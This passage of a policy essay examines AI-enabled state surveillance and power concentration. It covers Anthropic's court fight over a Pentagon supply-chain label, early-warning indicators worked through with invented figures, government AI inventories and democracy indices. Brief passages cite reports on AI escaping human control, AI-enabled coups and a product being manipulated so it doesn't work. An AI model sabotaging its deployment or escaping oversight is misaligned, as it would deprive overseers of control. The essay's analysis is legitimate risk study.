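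Much depends on what "lawful" covers. American intelligence agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an LLM could combine those records with other data to describe a person's life. An agency could do this for millions of people and maintain that each step was legal. In a brief supporting the company, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it.

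Two courts have reached opposite results because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one label. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and that nothing suggested it would sabotage its own software. Anthropic couldn't enforce its restrictions technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. She noted that the government had kept negotiating with a company it was calling a danger. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

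On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The law in that case covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it doesn't work, and the majority decided that good intentions don't matter. Anthropic said it had no hidden off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use the same version for ever. The judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

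Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law didn't cover a company that openly enforces restrictions on its product, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

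When software replaces human listeners, a supplier that refuses can make up for some of the lost resistance. It is a poor substitute because the military needs only one willing company, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want privacy to depend on private talks between a company and the military. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) calls on Congress to set the limits by law.

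The dispute was about the surveillance of citizens, so in one way it supports the view that the dangerous uses needn't be tried on weak groups first. But Anthropic's restriction covered only Americans. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse intelligence about foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and have much less protection under American law. Agencies can therefore get good at this kind of analysis by using it on people abroad while companies, judges and officials argue over whether to allow it at home.

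### Courts, elections and slow offices

Many people think ordinary institutions would stop most attempts to use AI to concentrate power. Judges can block a programme, voters can remove the people behind it, and large organisations take years to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt it much more slowly than laboratories improve it.

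Some of the surveillance cases support this. A new mayor ended Baltimore's flights, and the American face-scanning app for local police disappeared from Google's app store soon after its release. But government offices aren't always slow. ICE agents were using Mobile Fortify on the street about three months after the date on its privacy document, and within a few months SAVE went from checking individual immigrants to checking whole voter rolls. When an agency already has the data and its leaders want to move quickly, little may slow it down.

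Courts and elections also work only if enough people obey them. When a judge orders an agency to stop searching a database, somebody in the agency has to stop. As long as police officers make the arrests, they can refuse to. But Davidson and his colleagues worry that a leader whose AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers might be able to ignore both the judge and the voters. They and the people who trust in institutions therefore disagree most about how soon governments will let AI carry out orders as well as gather information.

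How quickly courts act also depends on who brings the case. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures in March 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but it sped up the case and heard arguments in May. Britain's privacy regulator took 19 months to rule on the tagging of asylum seekers, by which time the pilot had ended. Dutch welfare claimants waited about 15 years for a court to stop searches of their records. A leader who started with judges or large companies could expect a legal fight within weeks, while one who started with asylum seekers might have a year or more before any court or regulator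 ruled.

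## Can first uses on weak groups serve as an early warning?

Courts and regulators can take more than a year to rule on a tool used on asylum seekers, so anyone who wants to know where it will be used next needs an earlier sign. Eubanks and Doctorow suggest, in effect, looking at the people governments and companies already watch. This works only if first use on a weak group is a good early-warning indicator, an observable sign that later harm is more likely and that appears soon enough to act on.

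A good indicator appears in most of the cases that end badly and in few of the others. It also appears early, in records that people outside the government can read. Few signs meet all these criteria. A pilot in a refugee camp can come decades before a tool reaches the public, but many pilots never lead to wider use. A search of a state's whole voter roll proves that a tool has spread, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

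A case can end badly if the tool reaches the general public or if a government uses it to weaken its opponents. Pegasus spyware is an example of the second, so a warning sign that predicted only mass use would have missed it.

### One thousand invented tools

Suppose governments introduce 1,000 monitoring tools and 100 are eventually used on the general public. Someone who knows nothing else about a tool should put its chance of spreading at 10 per cent.

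Now suppose that 80 per cent of the tools that spread began with a pilot on non-citizens, as did 40 per cent of the tools that didn't spread. Suppose also that officials added citizens' records to the database for 60 per cent of the tools that spread and 10 per cent of the others.

| What an observer knows | Tools that spread | Tools that didn't | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
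| There was a pilot on non-citizens | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Officials added citizens' records | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Both, if the signs are independent | 48 | 36 | 57% |

The calculation is the same as for flagged prison calls. For example, of the 440 tools first piloted on non-citizens, 80 (18 per cent) spread.

Adding citizens' records is a stronger warning sign than a pilot on non-citizens. It is six times as common among tools that spread as among those that don't, while a pilot is only twice as common. More of the tools that spread had a pilot than added citizens' records, but many tools that didn't spread also had one.

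The 57 per cent figure depends on one sign not making the other more likely, either among the tools that spread or among those that didn't. That is doubtful, because a single decision can produce both signs. A minister who wants more deportations may pay for a pilot and order two agencies to join their databases in the same month.

In the extreme case, officials add citizens' records only to tools they have already piloted on non-citizens. Both signs then appear for 60 tools that spread and 90 that didn't, so a tool with both signs has a 40 per cent chance of spreading, the same as the citizens' records alone would give. Longer lists of signs have the same weakness, because seven signs that all follow from one change of government are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

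### Signs that a tool will reach the public

The 15 real tools coded earlier allow a rough check on the first of these signs. Four of the eight that spread widely had started with groups that had little political voice, and so had four of the seven that didn't. With a 10 per cent starting chance, the same calculation gives 9 per cent, so learning that a tool started with a weak group would make wide spread very slightly less likely. Coding every doubtful case in favour of the spread claim raises the figure to 15 per cent, and coding every one against it lowers it to 4 per cent. A sample of 15 hand-picked tools is too small to distinguish between these figures, and it can't be used to estimate the starting chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a pilot on non-citizens is much of a warning by itself.

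**Adding citizens' records to the database** looks like a more promising warning sign, since software can't find a person who isn't in the files it searches. SAVE was used on whole voter rolls after officials linked it to Social Security records, while EURODAC, which holds no citizens' data, is still used only on foreigners. But the warning can be very short, and with SAVE it was a few months at most. An agreement between two agencies to share data would be an earlier sign, as would the notice that American privacy law normally requires before an agency uses personal records in a new way. The plaintiffs in the SAVE case say the government didn't follow that law, so people may not get the notice in the cases where it matters most.

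**Wider legal authority** is easy to see and often comes with a public debate, but as a warning sign it produces both false alarms and misses. EURODAC's new rules would have been a false alarm, since they greatly extended the database without adding any EU citizens. Mobile Fortify would have been a miss, because ICE took it onto the street under powers it already claimed. EPIC points out that the app's paperwork called for a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". Draft regulations are more useful than finished laws because they show which group is next while people can still object. For example, an American proposal in November 2025 called for taking biometrics from citizens who sponsor an immigrant relative.

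**Access for local police** should matter because officers on patrol meet many more citizens than immigration agents do. But an agency with access may hardly use it. European police rarely search EURODAC, and states ran few voter checks through SAVE for 13 years, until the government let them upload names in bulk. A count of searches, or news that an agency has removed a limit on searching, is therefore better evidence than a list of agencies with access.

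### Signs of a threat to political competition

**Use at protests** is a poor predictor of mass surveillance, because few people go to protests, but it is directly relevant to whether a government is watching its critics. Some of this use is ordinary policing, such as looking for a man who threw a brick. A record of who attended protests in two states is more worrying.

By the time such a record exists, some of the harm has already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which is about AI systems escaping human control, borrows a distinction from intelligence work between an indicator, which is a pattern that would in theory signal danger, and an indication, which is documented evidence that the pattern is occurring. Face searches of American protesters became an indication in February 2026, when Bloomberg reported on them using federal records, four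 months before Secretary Mullin described them to Congress.

**The loss of an oversight body** has a clear date and is hard to hide. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. In March the Department of Homeland Security began closing its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, and in May ICE began using the face recognition app Mobile Fortify. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, reports that the department approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

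The order of events fits, but it is one sequence in one country, and governments also close offices to save money. Losing an overseer also doesn't show which tool is the threat, since it raises the risk from everything the overseer covered. It is a better warning of threats to political competition, because the loss of checks is half of what concentration of power means.

**Removal from a public register** is the least reliable of the signs. FedScoop compared the January and July 2026 editions of the department's AI inventory and found that one deleted entry was AskTSA, which helped staff sort travellers' questions and had no bearing on anyone's freedom. In a more troubling change, CBP reclassified an identity tool for travellers as lower risk, gave no reason and erased the safety information it had already published. A deleted entry is a good reason to ask why it was removed, but it is weak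 evidence of anything until someone explains the removal.

None of these signs would reveal an attempt to take power that focused on generals, judges and rivals. Military contracts would give better warning of the kind of takeover described in *AI-enabled coups* than conditions in a refugee camp would.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

American agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, under an order from 2020 that Congress later made law. Outsiders can use these inventories to see how fast an agency's use of AI is growing and what it is for. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 uses, nearly 37 per cent more than six months earlier, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), and ICE alone had added 25. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports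 that law enforcement was the most common purpose.

But the inventory often lists tools late. Mobile Fortify had been in use for eight months before it appeared there. 404 Media reported on it from leaked emails after five weeks of use, about seven months before the inventory listed it. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews ran for a year before the department listed it as deployed.

Officials also decide how much each entry must contain. Uses in areas such as policing and biometrics count as high-impact by default and need extra safeguards, unless the agency decides that the output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. The department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that the rules had presumed to be high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records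 and warrants. The department reasoned that the tool produces only addresses, but an address is important to an officer looking for someone to deport.

Other agencies reveal less. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department calls its own inventory incomplete and withholds some information, though the inventory shows the FBI going from 19 AI uses to 50 in a year. Intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory at all, so the public record omits the tools most likely to interest a leader who wants to watch rivals.

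The European Union's register should eventually be easier to use. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part to be searchable and machine-readable. Outsiders can't see when entries are added to or removed from the non-public part, which holds police and migration systems. Even officials with access to that part see only shortened entries. Under the rules reproduced by the European Commission, these entries leave out the description of the data a system uses, and public authorities don't have to include a summary of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

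Nobody can use the register yet. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission has apparently delayed it until the second half of 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a letter in which 60 organisations, public bodies and individuals opposed a plan to let companies skip registration by declaring that their systems weren't high-risk. Campaigners kept the duty to register in the July 2026 text, so the public part of the register should show how often companies make that declaration.

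Procurement records often give the earliest warning, because an agency usually has to ask for a product before it can use one. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists an August 2025 notice in which ICE said it intended to buy an iris-scanning app and database without competitive bidding. ICE's questions to companies about voiceprints came even earlier in the buying process. These records show what officials want, and some of the plans will never be carried out. The records also miss surveillance that an agency doesn't have to buy, such as Baltimore's first surveillance flights.

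Court filings come late but can contain details that no agency would publish. Messages between Border Patrol agents and local officers came out only because a driver sued, and The Biggish traces the figure of 100,000 Mobile Fortify scans to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. But a complaint is one side's account, and people without lawyers rarely file one.

Researchers are also trying to measure government AI use without asking the governments. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) ran public documents from several countries through software that detects AI-written text and tracked the results from 2021 to 2026. This method can show that a ministry has started using LLMs, but not whether the police are using one to read phone call transcripts, because the police don't publish what they find in the transcripts.

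Democracy indices cover the political side. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use the judgements of thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of features. They find that the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. The score for how well Congress can check the president fell by a third that year, to its lowest point in over a century, while election scores stayed stable.

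If checks on a leader usually weaken before elections do, a drop in the score for checks could warn of a later drop in the score for elections. But the 2025 scores came out in March 2026, when ICE had already been using Mobile Fortify for ten months. A single overall score can also hide weakening checks. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026) argue that composite indices are poor at capturing the moment when a democracy breaks down, though their paper introduces a rival tool.

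National scores are even less useful for detecting a first use. Freedom House, an American organisation, publishes yearly internet-freedom scores that take state surveillance into account, but each score covers a whole country, so a pilot that tags 600 asylum seekers in Britain would hardly affect Britain's score.

### Published lists of warning signs

Several groups have tried to describe what AI-enabled concentration of power would look like, but none is known to have tested a list of warning signs on both cases that ended well and cases that ended badly.

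*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) comes closest to a usable list. It compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices under different kinds of government and finds six recurring features:

- overreliance on automation
- large-scale joining of data
- the merging of administrative and military systems
- gaps in oversight
- users who don't follow the rules
- harm to protected groups

These features don't depend on very advanced AI, and they turn up in democracies as well as autocracies, so looking only at the newest models or the worst governments would miss some cases. The study covers only systems that had already done something worrying, so it doesn't show how often the same features occur in harmless ones. Tax offices, for example, also join data on a large scale, often to save people from filling in forms.

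*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, scores 27 countries on their exposure to such backsliding, using 29 indicators about AI and 88 about democracy in general. Denmark ranks safest, with 86.2 points, and China ranks last, with 28.6. This is unsurprising, since three quarters of the indicators measure democracy in general. The order also depends on how the scores are combined. New Zealand is tenth if a country's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, but nineteenth under a method that penalises imbalance. The researchers call the index an early pilot and leave surveillance for later work.

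*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes measuring how much power companies, governments, universities and civil society have over one another, but so far the index is only a design. Its starting categories would also hide the people who matter most here, because "civil society" includes the whole public, from prisoners to company directors. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer a definition instead of indicators. AI must help a few people gain power, they must use it to disempower a majority, and the result must become very hard to reverse. A tool used only on refugees can't meet the second condition, so a first use is still far from the outcome that worries them.

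The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift*, a list from a group of former American security officials, covers political and legal changes. It acknowledges that no single sign predicts much and recommends adding the signs up. But if several signs share a cause, the total can look more convincing than it is.

### False alarms, secrecy and gaming

In the invented example, a campaigner who raised the alarm at every pilot on non-citizens would be wrong 360 times out of 440. Waiting for both signs would cut the false alarms to 36, but the campaigner would then miss 52 of the 100 tools that spread. The better choice depends on what the alarm leads to. A weak sign justifies a letter asking an agency for its error rates, because sending one takes almost no effort, but a lawsuit may take years and needs better evidence.

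A warning that works can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Britain's privacy regulator told the Home Office it would act if officials tracked people on the same basis again. If GPS tags never reach another group, a future researcher may count the pilot as a false alarm, even though the regulator's warning may be why the tags didn't spread.

Secrecy does more damage, because it makes the absence of signs hard to interpret. Among the invented tools, one with neither sign has less than a 2 per cent chance of spreading. But suppose officials hide both signs for half the tools that later spread. Then 54 of the 540 tools that appear to have neither sign would spread. That is 10 per cent, the same chance as for a tool about which nobody knows anything. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people seeking power may deliberately obscure what is happening and remove safeguards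 that get in their way, so the signs may be least reliable in the most serious cases.

Officials can also change what they report without changing what they do. If journalists treat "deployed" as a sign of danger, an agency has a reason to write "pilot". ICE has already changed the label on its number-plate tool from "deployed" to "pilot", without explaining why. If "high-impact" attracts attention, agencies will apply that label to fewer tools.

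Old copies of a register make changes to it harder to hide, because anyone can compare the versions. Payments to suppliers and counts of searches are also harder to disguise than a tool's label. The best protection may be to use several sources that different people control. An agency writes its own inventory, but it doesn't choose what a supplier tells investors or what a judge orders it to hand over.

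### The people who were watched first

There is a more basic objection to using refugees and prisoners as a warning system, which is that harm to them matters whether or not it predicts anything. Suppose that a tool does 10 units of harm to people in a camp and would do another 200 if it reached the public. With a chance *p* of spreading, the expected harm is

10 + 200*p*

At a 10 per cent chance, that comes to 30 units. If better evidence lowers the chance to 4 per cent, the total falls to 18. Someone who cares about the camp only as a signal will feel relieved, although nothing has changed for the people living there.

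Treating first uses as a warning can also lead to the wrong remedy. A law that kept a tool inside refugee camps for ever would stop it from spreading but leave the refugees under surveillance. The EU's AI Act does something similar with its ban on most live face recognition in the street, which doesn't cover borders. Voters have good reason to welcome that ban, but it doesn't help asylum seekers at the border.

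The first group a tool is used on needs allies, and the Dutch welfare claimants who defeated SyRI had them. People usually defend appeals to self-interest, like Dorothy's warning to Eubanks, as a way to bring in such allies. But the Dutch survey on intelligence operations gives little reason to think that self-interest persuades people, since it linked opposition to concern for other people's privacy and not to worry about one's own.

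Relying on the prediction that a tool will spread is also risky for the group it is first used on. A campaigner who argues that a tool must go because it will soon reach everyone loses the argument if it hasn't done so after twenty years, even if it has harmed the first group. If the iris software in Peshawar wrongly matched a returning Afghan to somebody else in 2002, that person went home without a travel grant, whether or not the software was later used on other people.
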